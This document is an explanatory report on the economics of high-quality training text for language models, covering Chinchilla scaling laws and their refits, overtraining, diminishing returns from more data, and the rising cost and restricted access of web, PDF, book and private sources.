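# The economics of high-quality training text: costs, diminishing returns and forecasts of exhaustion

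## What does a language model need text for, and what counts as good text?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes an answer, an essay or a working computer program by repeatedly drawing the next piece from those probabilities. Developers train the model on an enormous body of existing writing, most of it from the public web, and adjust it after every batch to make its predictions slightly better. Training mainly requires text and computing power, and historically only the computing power was expensive.

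### Tokens, loss and compute

Developers first split text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts one token at around 0.8 of a word in large samples of English. A trillion tokens is therefore about 800 billion words, or some eleven million novels. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is measured by the number of parameters, N.

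The score for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The loss is the average of these scores over text kept out of training, and lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

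Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these unusually fully for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining came first and used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. The next stage, "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question-answering, more than half of them machine-written. A third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks, many with answers that a program can check. Training the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and about 47 of those days were spent on the stages before post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would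 cost $2.75 million.

An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the OLMo 2 models trained for between 1 and 1.5 epochs, depending on size. But the number of epochs doesn't include repetition within the dataset itself. The later Olmo 3 made at most one pass over its pretraining dataset, but its developers had put up to seven copies of the best web pages into that dataset. The number of unique tokens, which counts repeated text only once, was therefore smaller than the number of tokens the model trained on.

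Compute follows from the size of the model and the number of tokens it sees in training, D. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way to a prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20.2 billion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10⁹ × 20.2 × 10⁹, or about 1.21 × 10²⁰, floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model half that size on twice the text takes the same amount of compute, but finding out whether the smaller model would be better requires experiments.

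### The Chinchilla formula

Until 2022, the accepted advice was to use extra compute mainly for larger models rather than more training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the number of tokens only 1.8 times. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

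Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is a floor that no amount of training can lower, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the penalty for a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the penalty for having seen too little text. These penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β respectively.

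Now fix the compute. Since C depends on the product of N and D, a developer can add 1% to one and take about 1% from the other at no cost. Doing so lowers the loss whenever the two changes have unequal effects, so the best split is the point where they are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Because the two fitted exponents are close, both sides of the equation shrink at almost the same rate when N and D grow in the same proportion. The equation stays nearly balanced, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. That ratio depends on the constants and is about 20.

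The team then tested the prediction at scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison rests on one pair of large models, but the gap was wide, and Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every other test too. The result also left developers short of training text. By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on.

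Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the constants printed in 2022 imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding made the printed formula worse. Their refit gives around 20 again, with a best ratio near 23 for the small case above and near 18 at Chinchilla's budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper are ambiguous by up to 15%, but all three possible readings still gave about 20. The ratio is therefore solid for the data behind it, but it can differ for other data. Besiroglu and colleagues point to work by Bi and others in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter.

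The formula also applies only to fresh text. Every training run used to fit it lasted less than one epoch, so D counts only new tokens, and the fit can't show how much a model gains from a second or tenth pass over the same text. Lovelace and colleagues found that counting repeated tokens as new makes the predicted loss too low, and that the error grows with more repetition.

### Why developers ignore the rule

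Few developers now train at 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to the public must also pay to run it. Each token the model produces takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper on every request.

Using the formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would match its loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. The developer would need 2.6 times the text and about 30% more training compute, but would then pay half as much for each token of output. With enough users, that saving exceeds the cost of the extra training. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated combined training and serving costs and concluded that a developer expecting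 around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. This deliberate practice is called overtraining.

Serving cost matters even more when a system generates many answers to the same question and picks among them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues for overtraining models used this way. Its examples of overtrained models include Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (roughly 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion (roughly 890 per parameter).

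In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked how far this has gone in 257 base models (models before post-training) whose developers report both numbers.

| Type and size of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ("dense"), under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| Ordinary, 1–10 billion | 1,040 |
| Ordinary, 10–100 billion | 210 |
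| Mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token | 1,640 per active parameter |

At the median ratio, an 8-billion-parameter model trains on more than 8 trillion tokens, compared with 160 billion under the 20-token rule. Overtraining is therefore a large part of why even small models need so much text. These counts include repeated tokens, so they somewhat overstate the demand for distinct text.

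The benefit of the last tokens is somewhat uncertain. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that a formula fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimates the benefit of additional tokens at such extremes. The half-size calculation above is a modest extrapolation, to about 100 tokens per parameter, but the same constants would be much less reliable at several thousand.

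### What makes text good

The formula treats a page of a physics textbook and an equally long page of spam the same, though they are plainly not equally valuable. There is no accepted measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues use what they call "a fairly vague working definition", under which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model.

Developers can apply this definition even if it is vague. To judge a candidate dataset for midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model that had received 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The candidate counted as good text if the first model did better. For the pretraining mix, they trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different proportions of the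 sources and used the scores to estimate which proportions would work best.

Books and encyclopedias are better training text than YouTube comments, but they are not always better than web text as a whole. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Penedo and others in which web text, after careful filtering and removal of duplicates, outperformed datasets drawn from human-curated sources. In another study they cite, raising the web share of a mixed collection to between 40% and 70% improved the model substantially.

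*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) examines the most common kind of filter, a classifier that learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then scores every web page and keeps the top fraction. Stricter selection generally produced models that answered more science questions correctly but were often worse at predicting the text of the trusted collection. Training on the selected web pages could also work better than training on the trusted collection itself, even when that collection was large enough to train on.

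The paradox is resolved by how the score works. It ranks a page by how much more likely the page is in the trusted collection than on the ordinary web, so a page typical of both ranks low. The filter therefore keeps text that is unlike the noisy bulk of the web, and favours only the parts of the trusted collection that also differ from that bulk. Using the whole trusted collection means training on its dull and messy pages too.

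It is doubtful that such scores measure quality in any deeper sense. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if they did, a model trained on high-scoring text should do better than one trained on low-scoring text, even when both are tested on low-scoring text. They found this advantage with mixtures of clean and deliberately corrupted documents but not with the classifier's rankings, which seem to track something closer to style and subject. Most of these experiments used small models and one school-science test, so the size of the effects may differ in large models.

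Which text counts as good also depends on the task. Ettinger and colleagues found a different best mix depending on whether they chose it by tests of coding, maths or general questions. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open corpus from the same line of work, reports that models trained without code predicted web text about as well as models trained with it, but predicted code distinctly worse. Any price for "high-quality text" is therefore for text that helps with some set of tasks.

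### Where the text came from

The bulk comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Developers add other sources around it. The corpus behind *Dolma* contains web pages, forum posts, academic articles, code from GitHub, Wikipedia, and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, lists what each source contributes:

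| Source | Share of the mix |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.07% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.57% |
| Code | 6.89% |
| Web pages with mathematical content | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% |

The previous generation relied even more on the web. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of 3.9 trillion tokens came from it. Reference works are too small to train on alone, however good they are. The encyclopedic part of that data, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, came to 3.7 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of about 185 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

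Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, note that developers have collected most training text "for virtually no cost", while spending on chips, energy and staff has climbed into the tens of millions of dollars for a single model. Some publishers and social media platforms have since signed licensing deals, but most authors get nothing. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at deliberately low wages, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

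The 20-token rule treats text as free apart from the compute needed to train on it, because compute is the only budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation. A developer who had to pay for each new token would choose a different ratio. Overtraining also depends on cheap text, and Kandpal and Raffel list nearly free web text among the reasons developers have preferred adding data to adding parameters.

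## How quickly do the returns to more text diminish?

The value of another trillion tokens to a developer depends on how much they would improve the model. A first estimate of that improvement is the amount by which the new text shrinks the data term, B/D^β, in the Chinchilla formula.

### The value of one more token

When a developer adds one token to a dataset of D tokens, the loss falls by approximately

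βB/D^(β+1)

The value of the next token drops faster than the dataset grows, because it is inversely proportional to the dataset's size raised to the power 1 + β, which is above 1. Hoffmann and colleagues published B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With those constants, ten times as much text makes the next token about one nineteenth as valuable (10^1.28 is about 19). An extra billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.00005 for a developer who has 1 trillion, and by about 0.0000026 for one who has 10 trillion.

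Returns diminish more slowly when the amount of text grows by a constant proportion than when it grows by a constant amount. Every tenfold increase multiplies the data term of the loss by 10^-0.28, or 0.52, whatever the starting amount. The term is about 0.18 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.094 at 10 trillion and 0.049 at 100 trillion, compared with a total loss of around 2 for a model like Chinchilla. But going from 1 to 10 trillion tokens takes 9 trillion new tokens and lowers the loss by 0.085, while the next tenfold increase takes 90 trillion and lowers it by 0.045.

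### How much the answer depends on the constants

The printed constants are inaccurate enough to matter here. Besiroglu and colleagues found a more precise exponent, 0.2849, in comments in the 2022 paper's source file. Rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fit also stopped too early, which made the constants less accurate still. One of the 2022 team's lead authors later traced the early stop to software that averaged the errors instead of summing them. The refit, based on 240 runs, gives B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, and raises the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82.

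With the refit's larger β, each tenfold increase in text removes 57% of the data term instead of 48%, but text buyers gain less in absolute terms because the term is smaller to begin with. The refitted data term is only 0.085 at 1 trillion tokens, and going from 10 to 100 trillion lowers it by 0.021, less than half the reduction calculated from the printed constants. In the refit, much of the loss attributed to scarce text under the 2022 constants becomes part of the floor, which more text can't reduce.

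These two accounts are hard to distinguish with data from the original experiments. At 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term add up to 1.995 with the unrounded 2022 constants and 2.015 with the refit. At 100 trillion tokens, far more than any of the runs used, the sums are 1.736 and 1.833, a gap about five times as wide.

The fitted constants also change with the text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. They found β = 0.435, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.47 that excludes both earlier values.

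| Constants | β | Data term at 1 trillion tokens | At 10 trillion | At 100 trillion | Text needed to halve the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.28 | 0.179 | 0.094 | 0.049 | 12 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.285 | 0.157 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 11 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.085 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 7 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.435 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 5 times |

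The last row extrapolates more than thirtyfold from small experiments even at 1 trillion tokens, and its corpus differs from DeepMind's, so its close match with the refit at 10 trillion may be a coincidence. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn that the constants also depend on the model's architecture, the training recipe and even the convention for counting parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a classical result that limits how optimistic such estimates can be. Under it, the data term can't shrink faster than 1/D^0.5, so a tenfold increase in data would always leave at least 32% of that term.

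The shape of the formula is another source of error. Bryant and Liu fitted it to the Chinchilla runs, leaving out those with the largest datasets, then used it to predict the runs they had left out. The typical error was 2.7%, or about 0.05 on a loss of 2, which is more than the predicted gain from increasing the training text from 10 to 100 trillion tokens.

Different constants may fit the same training runs equally well but give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the formula in the standard way, and searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the standard method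 didn't find the best fit, leaving the fitting error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. More thorough searches generally narrowed the range. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed 75-fold.

The value of the next 90 trillion tokens is therefore much less certain than the 20-token rule. The fits in the table give estimates from 0.02 to 0.045, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

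### Why compute loses value when text is fixed

More compute lowers the loss only by allowing a larger model, more training tokens, or both. A larger model shrinks only the model-size term of the loss, while more tokens shrink the data term. A developer who runs out of new text can keep enlarging the model, but that won't reduce the data term.

The table compares two ways of adding compute, starting from Chinchilla and using every token once. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters give a model term of 0.082 and its 1.4 trillion tokens give a data term of 0.075, so the removable loss is 0.157.

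| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Removable loss if only the model grows | Removable loss if model and text grow equally | Text needed for equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.104 | 4.4 trillion |
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.069 | 14 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 44 trillion |

Putting the first tenfold increase in compute entirely into a larger model works almost as well as also adding text. After that, the gap between the two columns grows quickly. With text fixed, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss only as much as about a 36-fold increase would if the text grew too, and the removable loss can never fall below 0.075. Training again on the same text, or on rewritten versions of it, can lower that limit somewhat, but Qin and colleagues find that this gain also levels off.

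The additive formula may still overestimate large models, because it implies that a larger model always does better, however little text there is. In practice, a model with far more capacity than its data requires can memorise the data and then predict unseen examples worse. Bryant and Liu therefore add a penalty that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. Under their formula, every dataset has a best model size, beyond which even unlimited compute gives a worse result. Their clearest evidence comes from a small experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, where the best size was around 250,000 parameters. The evidence for language is less direct. In all five published collections of language-model runs they tried, their formula predicted the runs with the largest datasets better than the Chinchilla formula did, though this doesn't prove that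 the penalty is the reason.

Some evidence also suggests that text is worth more to a larger model. In the Chinchilla formula, an extra token lowers the loss equally for a small model and a huge one, because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that raises the sum of these terms to a further power, γ. If γ is below 1, the same token helps a larger model more. On one large set of runs, this change more than halved the error in predicting the loss of models trained on more data than those used for the fit. It also did better in most, but not all, of the other comparisons.

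### What a small fall in loss is worth

A fall of 0.02 to 0.045 from a loss of 2 is small per token, but it adds up over a passage because the loss is a per-token average. If the loss on a 100-token passage falls by 0.045 per token, the model assigns the whole passage about 90 (e^4.5) times the probability it did before. A fall of 0.021 makes the passage about 8 times as probable.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their progress by this measure, which he calls log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The total fall from GPT-3.5 to that model is only 0.23, so differences in the second decimal place can matter. OpenAI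 measures the loss on its own code, so these differences can't be compared directly with the figures for general text above.

A given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't require more web text.

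Loss can also start falling faster without a similar acceleration in measured capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, and that the loss on single tokens doesn't measure this.

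The acceleration is also a reason to doubt any forecast based on one fixed curve. If A, B, α and β are constant, the loss should fall more and more slowly unless compute and text grow much faster than before. Better training methods or better text may have shifted the curve, but a chart of loss against release date can't separate those causes from a jump in spending.

### What the average hides

Average loss weights each field by its share of the test text, so a large improvement in a small field barely changes it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns tax law, and new training text lowers the loss on those tokens from 2.5 to 1.5. The model now predicts text about tax law much better, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0001. Under the printed 2022 constants, a developer with 1 trillion tokens would get the same fall by adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary text, which might contain almost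 nothing about tax.

The returns to more text can remain high for rare facts after average performance has nearly stopped improving. If a fact comes up once in every 200 billion tokens, a dataset of 1 trillion tokens mentions it about five times and one of 10 trillion about fifty times. Enlarging the model won't help it learn a fact that no document mentions or gives grounds to infer.

The gains can be uneven, as Hoffmann and colleagues found when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

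| Test text | Gopher | Chinchilla | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.656 | 0.548 | 16% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.938 | 0.833 | 11% |
| Code from GitHub | 0.377 | 0.337 | 11% |
| US court opinions | 0.513 | 0.476 | 7% |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 0.691 | 0.667 | 3% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 0.578 | 0.559 | 3% |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.142 | 1.111 | 3% |

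The two models differ in size as well as in training text, so these gains do not come from additional text alone. The figure for old books may also overstate the improvement, since popular out-of-copyright books exist in many copies and some of the test text could have been in the larger training set. Even so, a developer who looked only at web pages would have missed most of the improvement in code.

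Results on MMLU were also uneven. Chinchilla scored 67.2% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49.4%, but it scored lower than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43.0%). Some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so the lower scores may be due to chance.

A buyer of legal or medical text would want a curve for that field showing how much errors fall with each additional billion tokens. Such curves are hard to find. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages alone and on code alone, and both times found that model and data should grow at similar rates. That helps to divide a budget between model size and data, but it doesn't give the value of more code. The Olmo 3 team came closer when it compared candidate datasets, but it tested each one at only one size, so the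 results rank the sources without showing how quickly the returns to each one diminish.

Research on smaller datasets suggests that a single curve per field might not be enough either. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for choosing training examples and concludes that the best choice depends on the task and the budget. In one study it reviews, examples close to the target task worked best when that task differed from the original training data, while difficult examples worked best when the budget was large. In another study, on post-training, the complexity of the examples mattered most, and adding variety brought diminishing returns.

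## Why does each further source of good text cost more than the last?

Each further trillion tokens lowers the loss by less than the one before, and it usually costs more to get as well. Part of the cost of a source is fixed. The developer has to write software, negotiate access or scan paper, however much text comes out. Call this F. Processing adds a further cost, v, for each token. If the source yields U tokens that the developer doesn't already have, the average cost of a new token is

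F/U + v

A developer who wants the most text for the money starts with the cheapest source. For most developers that was Common Crawl, whose archive is free. Later sources cost more because they are harder to access, each token needs more work, or the developer already has much of the text.

The order isn't strict. Developers used Wikipedia early, even though it is small, because it was clean and easy to download. Costs also fall when tools improve, or when someone who has paid the fixed cost publishes the result.

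### Another crawl of the same web

Common Crawl releases a new sample of the web roughly every month, and most of the text in each one has appeared in earlier samples. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, an English dataset of about 15 trillion tokens from 96 of these crawls. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, an average of 375 billion per crawl. The team then removed near-duplicates, meaning documents at least 75% alike, starting with the newest crawl and comparing each older one with the text already kept. This left only 4 trillion tokens, or about 42 billion per crawl. If every crawl costs the same to process, the overlap makes a distinct token nine times as expensive as the count before deduplication suggests.

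The text that the procedure kept was also worse. From one 2013 crawl, it kept about 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. After the team removed repeats within the discarded text, a model trained on it did better than one trained on the kept text, which contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. This is likely because well-maintained pages turn up in crawl after crawl, so text that appears in only one often comes from neglected pages.

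For the published dataset, Penedo and colleagues therefore removed near-duplicates only within each crawl. That left 20 trillion tokens, which further filters cut to 15 trillion, and many of those still repeat text from other crawls. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, removed exact copies across 101 crawls but near-duplicates only within each crawl, leaving 24 trillion tokens. Different filtering explains some of the gap between 4 trillion and 24 trillion, but the number of unique tokens also depends heavily on how alike two pages must be to count as duplicates.

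Common Crawl also counts web addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 783 million of them among that month's 2.16 billion pages, or 36%, and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 479 million among 2.10 billion, or 23%. Two crawls don't establish a trend, particularly as Common Crawl chooses how many familiar pages to revisit. A new address can also hold text already collected from another address. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) cut 9.5 billion pages to 3.9 billion by removing near-duplicates within crawls and between neighbouring ones, then repeated addresses within each year.

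A developer can run its own crawler, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, to reach pages that Common Crawl missed. Penedo and colleagues note that this takes considerable resources and expertise, so it adds a fixed cost that users of Common Crawl avoid.

### PDFs and scanned books

By early 2025, the FineWeb team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had used nearly all of Common Crawl's web pages and turned to the PDF files in the same archive. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of a crawl, but they are long, dense documents such as reports, government papers and manuals. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how much extra work they required.

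Until April 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 megabytes, Common Crawl cut off any file larger than 1 megabyte, which left many files incomplete. In one 2023 crawl, about a quarter of the PDFs were truncated, compared with 2% of the web pages. The team tried to download 303 million such files again and got 162 million, of which 137 million were of the right type. Many of the older links were dead.

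Extracting the text was harder. A PDF contains instructions for drawing marks on a page, and software has to work out which marks form words, columns and tables. The fastest program in the team's tests took 0.004 seconds a page. The program whose output trained the best models took 1.39 seconds, over 300 times as long, even after the team had nearly doubled its speed. Scanned pages needed a model that reads images, which processed about 5 pages a second on an H100 chip. The team couldn't afford to run that model on all 1.29 billion files, so they trained a classifier to pick out the roughly 29% that needed it.

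Exact copies made up around half of the documents extracted for FinePDFs, and Hugging Face eventually discarded about two-thirds of its initial collection. The final dataset contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, or roughly 3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025). Small models trained on a mixture of these documents and filtered web pages outperformed those trained on the strongest existing web dataset in the comparison.

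The PDFs were a large source, yielding 3 trillion tokens across all languages, compared with the 4 trillion distinct English tokens that Penedo and colleagues found in web pages. The PDFs cost more mainly because each page took much more work.

Library books need less sorting but supply far fewer tokens. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) turned the scans into a dataset of 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of about 12 billion parameters, but it is only 8% of what the PDFs supplied. Under 4% of the volumes were near-duplicates.

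Cargnelutti and colleagues took at least 15 days to retrieve the volumes, because most had to be converted before they could be downloaded. The scanned text had page numbers and running heads in the middle of sentences, and words split at the ends of lines. The team trained a small model to identify each line's type. It was right only 71% of the time, but that was enough to help them reassemble 860,000 volumes in five languages in about five days on a single Apple chip. Tables and maps remained hard to turn into usable text.

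This was cheap because Google had already scanned the books. Even rereading all 394 million pages with the image-reading model from FinePDFs would take only about 21,000 chip-hours, or $42,000 at $2 an hour. By contrast, scanning a million books would cost $10 million at an assumed $10 a volume.

Copyright limits the supply further. The team released only volumes listed as public domain in the rights database of HathiTrust, a library consortium. At least 60% of the whole collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so it contains little modern science. The first release also allowed only non-commercial use. A company that wants recent books has to deal with publishers.

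### Speech, closed platforms and private messages

Recorded speech must be transcribed before a language model can train on it as text. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour of speech gives about 11,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens would take about 90 million hours of recordings. Conversation is repetitive, transcripts contain errors, and much of the audio is on video platforms whose terms forbid bulk downloading.

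Permission is the main obstacle to using text from social networks, private forums and workplace chat. An outside developer needs the consent of the operator, and perhaps also of the users, who generally keep the copyright in what they write. European data-protection law also requires a legal basis for using personal data, and gives people rights to object to its use and to demand its erasure. Those rights are hard to honour once a model has been trained on the text. The operator's terms of service can give it a licence to use the posts, so the same text can be almost free for the operator but unavailable to its rivals.

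Private messages may contain an enormous amount of human writing, but they have stronger protection, so a developer can't treat them as merely a more expensive source. US law generally forbids email and messaging providers to disclose message contents to outsiders without consent, and EU law protects the confidentiality of communications. If a service uses end-to-end encryption, even the operator can't read the messages. Deleting names doesn't make messages safe to use, since other details can identify the writer and models sometimes reproduce training text word for word.

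### How access to the web has narrowed

Even the web, the cheapest source of text, has become harder to use. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers not to visit particular pages, though a crawler can ignore the request.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the change. It audited about 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample combined the 2,000 largest domains in each dataset, about 3,950 after removing overlaps. The other was 10,000 domains drawn at random from the 10 million that appear in all three. For each domain, the audit used the Wayback Machine, a web archive, to check monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain's tokens as restricted if robots.txt completely shut out at least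 one of seven organisations: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

The restricted share of tokens in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. On the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. News sites had the largest increase, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that websites could use to refuse their AI crawlers.

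These figures overstate what most developers lost, because a domain counted as restricted if it blocked even one organisation. On the largest C4 domains, robots.txt shut out OpenAI from 25.9% of the tokens but Meta from only 4.1%. Terms of service appeared to place some restriction on far more text, 45–55% of all tokens, but those estimates are rough (the margin of error for RefinedWeb is 30 percentage points), and most crawlers ignore the terms in practice. Longpre and colleagues also projected that by April 2025 robots.txt would close off another 2–4% of all tokens, and 7–11% of those on the largest domains.

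Later counts mostly measure websites instead of tokens, so they can't test that projection directly. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fetched robots.txt from the million most visited sites in September 2025 and also checked 3,668 news outlets. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, gives figures for 2026 in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, as does Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, examined a random sample of startups.

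| Sites | Source | What robots.txt blocks | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited, 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited, 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | OpenAI's training crawler | 25.2% |
| News outlets, 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | OpenAI's training crawler | 34.2% |
| Sites tracked by IPTC, 2026 | IPTC | Common Crawl | 41.3% |
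| Popular newspaper sites, 2026 | Zyte | At least one named AI crawler | 64% |
| 569 startups, October 2026 | Mehri and colleagues | At least one AI training crawler | 3.2% |

The range is wide because sites have different interests. A startup wants readers to find its marketing pages, while a newspaper sells its text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of the news outlets a media-rating site judged highly factual blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it judged least factual. A developer who obeys robots.txt therefore loses a larger share of reliable reporting than the blocking rate across all websites would suggest.

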